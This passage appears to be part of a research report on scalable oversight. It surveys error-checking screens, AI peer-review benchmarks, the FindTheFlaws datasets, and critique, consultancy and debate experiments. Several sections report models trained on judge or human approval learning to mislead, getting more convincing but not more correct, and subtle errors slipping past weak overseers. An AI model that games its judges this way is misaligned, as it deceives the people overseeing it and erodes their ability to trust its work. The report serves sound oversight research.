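Even so, the pooled results show that researchers can often tell which published findings won't hold up, without necessarily finding a particular mistake. But the traders in these projects were mostly researchers, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy from people who can't follow the studies. A market also needs a test at the end to settle the bets.

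### Two screens that need no expertise

A reader can find some errors by arithmetic. Suppose a psychology paper reports a comparison of two groups as *t*(38) = 1.70, *p* = .03. The *t* value measures how large the difference is relative to random variation, and 38, the degrees of freedom, depends on the number of participants. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. The *t* value and the degrees of freedom determine the *p*-value, which should be about .10. Either the paper wrongly presents the result as significant, or one of the other two numbers is wrong.

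*Statcheck*, a program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, finds statistical test results in a paper and recomputes their *p*-values. Nuijten and colleagues ran it on psychology papers published between 1985 and 2013. About half of the papers with results it could read contained at least one inconsistent *p*-value. In about one in eight, an inconsistency could have changed whether a result counted as significant. Some inconsistencies are harmless. For example, the program may not recognise a one-sided test, which halves the *p*-value.

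The program reads only results in a standard format, and it can't tell whether the authors chose the right test or whether the data are real. It also misses errors in numbers reported without related figures to check them against. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives the example of a relative risk printed as 1.70 instead of 1.07, which would make something that raises a risk by 7% appear to raise it by 70%. A paper may contain dozens of such estimates, and any of them could end up in a later policy analysis.

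The other screen, *GRIM* (granularity-related inconsistency of means), tests whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/20. They can't average 3.48, because 69/20 is 3.45 and 70/20 is 3.50. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised the test, applied it to 71 psychology papers and found at least one impossible average in 36 of them.

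GRIM catches fewer errors as the number of answers grows. If a paper reports the average of *n* whole-number answers to two decimal places, and *n* is below 100, only *n* of the 100 possible decimal endings can occur. A wrong average with a random ending therefore passes with probability *n*/100, which is 20% for 20 answers and 80% for 80. With 100 or more answers, every ending is possible and the test catches nothing. An overall average of 20 people's answers to five questions each already includes 100 answers. GRIM also doesn't work for quantities such as weight or reaction time, which need not be whole numbers.

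These screens suit a weak overseer because they work equally well whoever wrote the paper. But neither would flag page 23 of the heat-pump report, because the arithmetic there is correct and the fault is in the model's inference from it. The screens are also easy to satisfy, since an AI system can run them on its own report and correct whatever they flag. Someone who invents a complete dataset and analyses it correctly will also pass both.

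### When more reviewers help

If one reviewer misses most errors, an editor can ask several. Suppose each reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and their misses are independent, so one reviewer missing an error doesn't change the chance that another catches it. Then *k* reviewers together catch a share 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k* of them. Three reviewers who each catch 30% together catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

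In practice some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer still catches 30% overall, but has a 60% chance of catching each error of one kind and no chance with errors of another kind, and the two kinds are equally common. Extra reviewers then help much less:

| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | Half the errors invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
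| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

The *BMJ* experiment suggests that real reviewers fall between the two columns, since they noticed biased randomisation far more often than most of the other errors. To catch those other errors, an editor would do better to add a reviewer with different expertise, such as a statistician, than another with the same expertise.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound paper, the chance that at least one of them flags it is 27%. If the editor acts only when at least two report the same problem, the false alarm rate falls to about 3% at most, but the three reviewers then catch only 22% of errors, fewer than one reviewer would alone.

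### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI models can read every page and appendix, and an editor can run many of them cheaply. Several groups have tested them with planted errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, planted 90 errors in copies of five papers on AI and tested a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Three later studies used newer models. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested models on papers from eight subject areas ranging from econometrics to genomics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

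| Subject of the papers | Best system | Caught by the best system | Caught by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Checker based on GPT-5 | 60% | only one tested |
| Eight subject areas | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% | 83% (six models) |
| Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |
| Astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | not given |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% | not given |

The best systems caught two to three times the share of errors that the medical reviewers did, but the papers and errors were different. The AI reviewers could also make far more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were correct.

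Results depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues first gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's rate to 53% and Gemini's to 37%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Nguyen and colleagues found that how a system reads a paper also affected the results. OpenAIReview reads one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. It caught 68% of the "faulty reasoning" errors, compared with 37% for a single request to review the whole paper.

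Checking a citation usually requires reading the cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, always retrieves that paper, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, an AI agent with access to the same online archive, never retrieved a cited paper. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seemed to recall the literature better.

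Zubeldia and colleagues also measured how often the systems' complaints were false. The systems reviewed unaltered copies of the papers, and a panel of AI models and checking programs assessed the complaints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. This figure is a share of complaints, not a false alarm rate as defined earlier. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

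The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all omissions, created by deleting passages from a paper. One deleted passage said that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and reported only the best one. An overseer could catch this particular omission with a checklist of what every report must state.

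Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make naturally. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors made by their authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single reading, but the researchers note that models used this way are more likely to accept complex mathematical claims without scrutinising them.

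Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers published by leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. The researchers examined 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, meaning they could affect results or seriously mislead a reader. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

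The 316 flags all came from papers in which the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake, so the 83% may not hold for flags in other papers. When nearly every paper has a flag, a flag alone gives little reason to doubt a paper's conclusion, and someone still has to decide which mistakes matter.

### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

Kim and colleagues compared AI reviewers with human ones. They took 82 papers with public human reviews from *Nature* and related journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether they were correct, whether they were significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for them. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

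| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were significant. Chance would not easily explain GPT-5.2's lead over that reviewer on all three standards, but it could easily explain the other two models' leads. The significance ratings are fairly subjective, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed only 60% of the time.

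The percentages also don't account for the length of the reviews. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while people could write as many as they liked. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 times to those by GPT-5.2, so an author would have received about twice as much useful criticism from the best human reviewer.

About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper, and 82% of these were correct. Some came from work that people tend to skip. In one case, GPT-5.2 read the submitted source code and found that the manuscript did not make clear which version of a calculation the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism admitted that they do not regularly check code because it takes too long.

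Kim and colleagues also measured how much reviewers overlapped by comparing each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of these pairs, and two human reviewers did in 3%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the human reviews were longer, averaging about nine criticisms to the AI reviewers' four. Two reviews that share two criticisms match in 2 of 81 pairs (2.5%) if each review has nine criticisms, but in 2 of 16 (12.5%) if each has four.

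The share of the humans' criticisms that AI reviewers also raised is a better guide to the value of adding more AI reviewers. One AI reviewer raised 27% on average, about the same as another human would. All three together raised 46%, but they would have raised about 61% if each one's misses had been independent of the others'. The shortfall could mean that the models share blind spots, or that some of the human criticisms were hard for anyone to think of.

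Other systems overlap less in the errors they catch. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions caught almost unrelated sets of citation errors, with a correlation of about 0.04. Separately they caught 47% and 27% of the errors, so together they would have caught about 60%. Only one of them read the cited papers, which suggests that systems with different methods may be less likely to miss the same errors.

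The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not providing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, although researchers at CERN, where the work was done, are not normally expected to publish all of this. The scientists also often complained that the AI reviewers made excessive demands, repeated one another or wrote vaguely. The AI reviewers also reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript devoted several lines and an equation to the correction.

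Newer models were not clearly better when Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with an AI judge in place of the scientists. The test measured what share of the best human criticisms each model also raised. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% and Opus 4.5 raised 38%, while GPT-5.4 raised 27% and GPT-5.2 raised 32%. When GPT-5.4 could make 15 criticisms instead of five, its share rose to 42% and the judge still approved about 95% of its criticisms, so the limit of five had kept out many good ones. All these models have since been superseded.

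### Four flawed papers in economic theory

A review can contain many good criticisms and still miss the error that makes the main result false. Toda tested whether AI models could find such errors in four published papers, each with a flaw that Toda had helped to identify or correct. The first question in each case named the result in doubt and asked, in effect, whether it was right. These were the models' first answers:

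| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | correct | correct | result correct, proof incomplete |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | correct | essentially correct | found the error |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | correct | correct | found gaps in the proof |

Toda used Gemini 3.5 Flash for every paper except the last, and switched to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for that one. Toda also tried Refine, a commercial reviewing tool, but only on Tirole's paper. It raised several minor points but missed the error.

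Kocherlakota's proof wrongly assumed that if a sequence of numbers never settles down, it must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√*t*) is a counterexample. As *t* increases through the whole numbers, the sequence swings between −1 and 1 forever, but ever more slowly, so the steps between neighbouring terms shrink towards zero. ChatGPT Pro produced a similar counterexample and then proved Kocherlakota's original statement in another way, which Toda found more elegant than the published correction.

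Tirole's paper was harder. Tirole later won a Nobel prize, other researchers have cited the paper more than 2,000 times, and its error went unnoticed for about 40 years. At one step, Tirole inferred that the interest rate must approach a particular value because another quantity shrinks to zero. This doesn't follow, because the interest rate could grow without limit as capital runs out. ChatGPT Pro noticed a different gap but accepted this step until Toda questioned it. It then agreed that the step was unjustified and, after several more prompts, constructed a counterexample with a complete proof.

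Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That is right about Tirole's paper, but in two of the others ChatGPT Pro found the error when given only the name of the proposition. It may have recalled the answer from its training, since corrections to those two papers had been in print for years. Recall is a less likely explanation for its counterexample to Tirole's result. The published correction was only weeks old, although a draft had been online since July 2025, and ChatGPT Pro's counterexample differed from the one in the correction. Toda had also switched off ChatGPT Pro's memory feature and web search.

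The Tirole case fits Christiano's argument that a fault is much easier to confirm than to find. However, Toda challenged the models only about flawed proofs, so it is unclear whether they recognised the flaws or would have given way to any confident objection, even to a sound proof. The counterexample is stronger evidence than the concession because an economist can check it by hand, or a proof assistant can after formalisation, without relying on the model's opinion.

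## Weaker judges reading a stronger model's reasoning unaided

The health ministry official knows far less about the subject than a peer reviewer would, but can still read all forty pages closely and decide whether they make sense. To measure how often such a reader notices a flaw, experimenters need to know where the flaws are. Most experiments on scalable oversight have recorded only whether the judge chose the right answer, so a judge who rejected a bad argument for a mistaken reason was scored as correct.

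### Five datasets with marked flaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, put together five datasets of questions with long written solutions, some sound and some flawed, and experts' notes on the flaws. The flaws came about in different ways:

- *Medicine*: GPT-4 answered 319 exam questions, chosen so that it got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians reviewed each answer without seeing the answer key. They could search the internet and typically spent 29 minutes on a question.
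- *Mathematics and related subjects*: GPT-4 inserted an error into each of 95 solutions written by experts, and the researchers checked and corrected the results by hand.
- *Science*: GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access.
- *Coding*: GPT-4 inserted bugs into working programs, and test cases confirmed that the programs now failed. The researchers kept bugs that GPT-4 itself then overlooked. GPT-4 also wrote arguments for and against each program, which programmers annotated.
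- *Law, surgery and Lojban*: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers to 113 questions, and at least two experts reviewed every sentence. Lojban is an artificial language with a strict logical grammar, and the questions asked which of two sentences was grammatical.

Each judge first had to say whether a solution, or in the last dataset a sentence, was correct or flawed. The researchers scored these verdicts with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of accepted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the judge accepts. For flawed items, the judge also had to describe the error, and another AI model decided whether the description matched the expert's.

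The researchers first tested models released up to February 2025. The conference version, *FindTheFlaws* (2026), added newer models, the latest released in May 2025. The table compares the best model on each measure with human experts.

| Material judged | Best model's F1 | Experts' F1 | Flaws named by best model | Flaws named by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
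| Science solutions | 0.80 | not measured | 69% | not measured |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.87 | not measured | 87% | not measured |
| Programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | not measured | not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Legal arguments | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban arguments | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgical arguments | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest judge of medicine, science and code. Claude models did well on law, where GPT-4o and the smaller o3-mini did very poorly. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came last on several tasks. The experts' leads over the best model were all small enough to be due to chance. In the first round of tests, the experts had been well ahead of every model on Lojban, but o3 then caught up. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the model scores are out of date, though the human scores are still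 informative.

The clinicians' result is the most worrying. Their F1 of 0.55 is not much better than the 0.44 a judge would get by accepting every answer. They flagged 44% of the flawed medical answers and 8% of the sound ones. They were qualified, had plenty of time, and were judging a model that got most of these questions wrong.

Some of this may be disagreement about medicine, since most of the clinicians had trained in Britain and the answer key was American, although the researchers left out 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the key's answer. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because the exam questions had been public for years and could have been in their training data.

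For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model got only about 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who had reviewed every answer, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' agreement with the model hardly changed. Telling overseers how often a system is wrong may therefore help some of them.

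Programmers did far better, flagging 98% of the faulty programs and 1% of the sound ones. They had an advantage over readers of a medical argument because they could run the programs. They had to support each rejection with an input on which the program failed.

### Rejecting an argument for the right reason

A judge can give the right verdict without finding the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as Claude Opus 4's, but GPT-4o was worse at naming the error.

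The hardest task used arguments with a correct verdict on whether a program worked but faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and the human experts did so in 26%. The low scores may partly reflect disagreement among the experts about what counted as the fault. Such arguments are also common. When GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on 648 programs, annotators found problems with its reasoning in 323 cases.

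These datasets measure how well judges detect flaws in the reasoning they read, but they were not designed to hold the author's ability fixed while making the judge weaker. Some of the judges, such as o3, were more capable than the GPT-4 models that produced the flaws. The scores therefore can't show how quickly detection falls as the capability gap grows.

### How training selects the errors a judge misses

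The models that produced these flaws had not been trained against the judges who later looked for them. Such training changes which errors remain, and a simplified calculation shows by how much.

Suppose 50 out of 100 answers are sound, 40 have obvious flaws and 10 have subtle ones. The judge accepts 90% of both the sound and the subtly flawed answers, and 10% of the obviously flawed ones. In each round of training, the developer makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

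| | Answers that are flawed | Judge's detection rate | Accepted answers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 74% | 22% |
| After one round | 22% | 35% | 17% |
| After two rounds | 17% | 14% | 17% |

Training against this judge improves the model, mostly by removing obvious flaws. But the judge accepts subtly flawed answers as readily as sound ones, so further training against it cannot reduce the ratio of subtly flawed answers to sound ones. The judge's detection rate falls from 74% to 14%, even though its ability has not changed.

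After two rounds, 17% of accepted answers are flawed, but someone who still relied on the original 74% would expect about 6%.

Irving's example of a Go model trained against a weak opponent has the same structure. He gave it to 80,000 Hours after Reed pointed out that people train superhuman Go programs without disaster. Those programs typically play against copies of themselves, which improve as they do, whereas a human overseer stays roughly the same. The damage is also easy to discover in Go because a stronger player will win, while the official may have no stronger reader to consult.

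Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect with AI judges. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it detected fell from 35% to 9%.

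The errors also got past judges that had taken no part in the training. In one run, the detection rate of a model from the same family and 3.5 times the size fell from 43% to 23%. A panel of three judges from different developers accepted an answer only if all three judges did. Averaged over three runs, the panel let through 44% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct ones, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

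The effect was so large partly because Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that are correct cannot exceed the share that are wrong. When the model could reason normally and got 76–88% of the problems right, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap is therefore small when a capable model does an easy task, but weak overseers matter most on hard tasks.

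Zhou also found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. When it was told to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one, it still accepted 72%. However, committing first works only if the judge can solve the problem, as this one usually could. It wouldn't help an official who can't estimate the effect of heat-pump subsidies.

### Training on human approval

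The best-known experiment with human judges is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), though later work has cast doubt on much of it. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings.

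Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted ratings for such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
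| Reading questions | Predicted preferences among chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, and the judges did not try less hard. When checking programs, the judges spent an average of 558 seconds after training, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

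Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and blamed major bugs for much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. They also found that the passages were cut so short that about 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was the easier way to earn a reward. When they fixed these problems in one of the two reading experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

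The reading figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give the model what it needs to answer. The correction did not include a rerun of the programming experiment, which deliberately used a weak reward based on two simple tests. In a LessWrong post about their re-examination, the researchers say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive follows from the selection argument, but its size in a well-built system needs better measurements.

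*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used four kinds of misleading language more often, including unverified claims. The test didn't measure how many people would have believed what the model wrote.

### Where the weaker overseer is stronger

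An overseer who is weaker overall may be stronger at a particular step. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their estimated rate of answering all four variants correctly four times each, which requires 16 right answers in a row, averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

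Small error rates add up in a long report. If a model gets each simple step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without one. Models may be more accurate on everyday material, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed.

People are not more reliable than the models on average. Individual raters working without a calculator got 91% of the original questions (one from each group of four) right, even after the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four raters could answer. But people and models tended to find different kinds of question hard, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images,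 which were among the easiest tasks for people. Perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

Different models often failed on the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while the models combined made few mistakes on the other three. A second AI model may therefore be a poor check on such steps, even if it comes from another company. A person may be a better check, even if they are worse than the model at most of the work.

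If the heat-pump report gets a chart of winter deaths wrong, the official may well notice by looking at the chart. They may also know that a subsidy scheme ended two years before the date assumed in the report. But this helps only if the official checks the steps that contain errors, and a well-written report gives no sign of which ones those are.

### Reviewing more work than people can read

A judge's detection rate also depends on how much time the judge has. The clinicians had about half an hour for each answer, but an overseer at work may have dozens of reports waiting. Software companies have the best records of how people review with a backlog, because they log who reviews each *pull request*, a proposed change to the code.

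*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had doubled. Because the company had also grown, total pull requests were 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

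| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, so these figures measure visible attention and can't give a detection rate.

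*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same pattern in code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%, so reviewers were paying less visible attention to both kinds of change.

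At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't prove that few errors passed, because a faulty change counts as a reversion only if someone notices the fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it.

Suppose that 4% of a company's changes are faulty, and that developers later notice half of the faulty ones and revert half of those they notice. The company then reverts 1% of its changes. If 8% are faulty but busier developers notice only a quarter of them, the company still reverts 1%, while unnoticed faulty changes rise from 2% to 6% of all changes.

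He and colleagues point out that reversions also miss code that works but is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. The researchers treat this comparison as only suggestive because they could not link fixes to the files the earlier changes had affected.

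The company could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by giving experienced engineers a random sample of accepted changes to re-examine and enough time to test each one. It could also plant bugs, as the medical researchers planted errors in manuscripts, provided that the planted bugs resemble those that reviewers miss now.

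## Help from critics and debating models

An official who can't find the flaw on page 23 may still recognise it when a critic points it out. The critic is an AI system that may be as capable as the one that wrote the report. The official doesn't have to trust the critic, only check the point it raises, which is less work than reviewing forty pages. This approach depends on Christiano's claim that confirming a fault is usually much easier than finding it.

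The critic has to be specific. An official who is told that "the buyers on page 23 were richer" can check one table, but one who is told only that "the statistics are weak" has to go back through the whole report. If the critic finds nothing, that is evidence that the report is sound only to the extent that the critic usually finds existing flaws.

### Three ways to question the same report

In a *critique*, the official gives the report to a second model and asks for faults. The model's output is that the heat-pump buyers earned more than the other households, that richer people tend to live longer, and that the report doesn't adjust for income. The official can check the incomes in the report's appendix. That leaves one harder question, which is whether income could explain the difference in deaths.

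In *consultancy*, the official can question only the model that wrote the report. The official asks whether the comparison on page 23 is fair. The model correctly replies that it compared households in the same regions and in houses of similar age, and it cites studies linking cold homes to deaths. It doesn't mention income, and the official doesn't know to ask. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this position. They also cite experiments in which many judges made mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

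In a *debate*, the report's author can respond to the critic. When the critic brings up income, the author says that comparing households within a region removes most differences in income. The critic replies that buyers earned more within every region, and the official looks at the appendix again. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. If so, a debater trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

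### Why hidden text made debate look good

Two early experiments tested critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then compared critiques of those programs. They recorded separately whether a critique was thorough and whether it reported bugs that didn't exist, because both can be true of the same critique.

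In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could see the story, and software checked whether their quotations from it were genuine.

| Help for the judge | AI judges correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
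| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Consultancy was at a disadvantage here because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, and the AI judges did little better. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy.

Hiding the story from the judges also helps explain why debate did so well. The judges lacked facts that debaters could supply with verified quotations, and once a debater had quoted the decisive line, the judge could often work out the answer. Debate can help in this way even if it does nothing for a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

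*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges with and without access to everything the debaters saw. When an article was withheld from the judges, all but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than unaided. However, every judge did best when given the article. In mathematics, coding, logic and science, where the judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not clearly gain, and Gemma 7B did worse.

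Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the consultant chose its own answer, as a model normally would. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions without a hidden article. Judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the consultant, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

### When the judge can see everything

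*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported a more demanding test. The judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and neither debater had to defend an answer it judged wrong. One copy of a strong model solved the problem, and another copy, the critic, stated whether it agreed and why. Both then argued their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model approved or rejected the answer. In the consultancy version, the first copy argued for its answer with no critic.

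The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests provided the ground truth for the programming problems, and the correct grids provided it for the puzzles. On their own, the strong models solved 60–74% of the tasks and the judges solved 13–65%.

The researchers scored the verdicts with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right answers and wrong ones. If a judge rejects *h* wrong answers, approves *m* wrong answers and rejects *a* right answers, its F1 score for rejections is 2*h* / (2*h* + *m* + *a*). The formula for approvals replaces *h* with the number of right answers approved. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

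The judge in this report's opening example rejected 40 of 50 flawed arguments and 95 of 950 sound ones. Its F1 score is 0.43 for rejections and 0.94 for approvals, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.69. A judge that approved everything would be right 95% of the time, but its F1 score for rejections would be 0 and its macro-F1 would be 0.49.

The table shows how debate compared with consultancy. The last two columns count approvals of wrong answers as a share of all verdicts.

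| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | False approvals, consultancy | False approvals, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

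False approvals fell by 7 to 10 points in the first three pairings, and the judges did not reject more correct answers. The small differences in the last two pairings could easily be due to chance.

These shares understate how many wrong answers the judges approved, because most answers were right. Opus 4.6 got about 39.5% of the puzzles wrong, so its judge, Opus 4.5, detected about 30% of the wrong answers after consultancy and 53% after debate. For the larger Qwen pairing, the detection rate rose from about 39% to 67%. Both improvements are large, but even after debate Opus 4.5 approved nearly half of the wrong answers. The judges also assessed only the final answers.

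The size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the solver's defence and construct its own test. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better in consultancy. Requiring the judge to construct a test may have led it to invent faults. In one debate, the judge rejected a correct program for a bug that the line above prevented.

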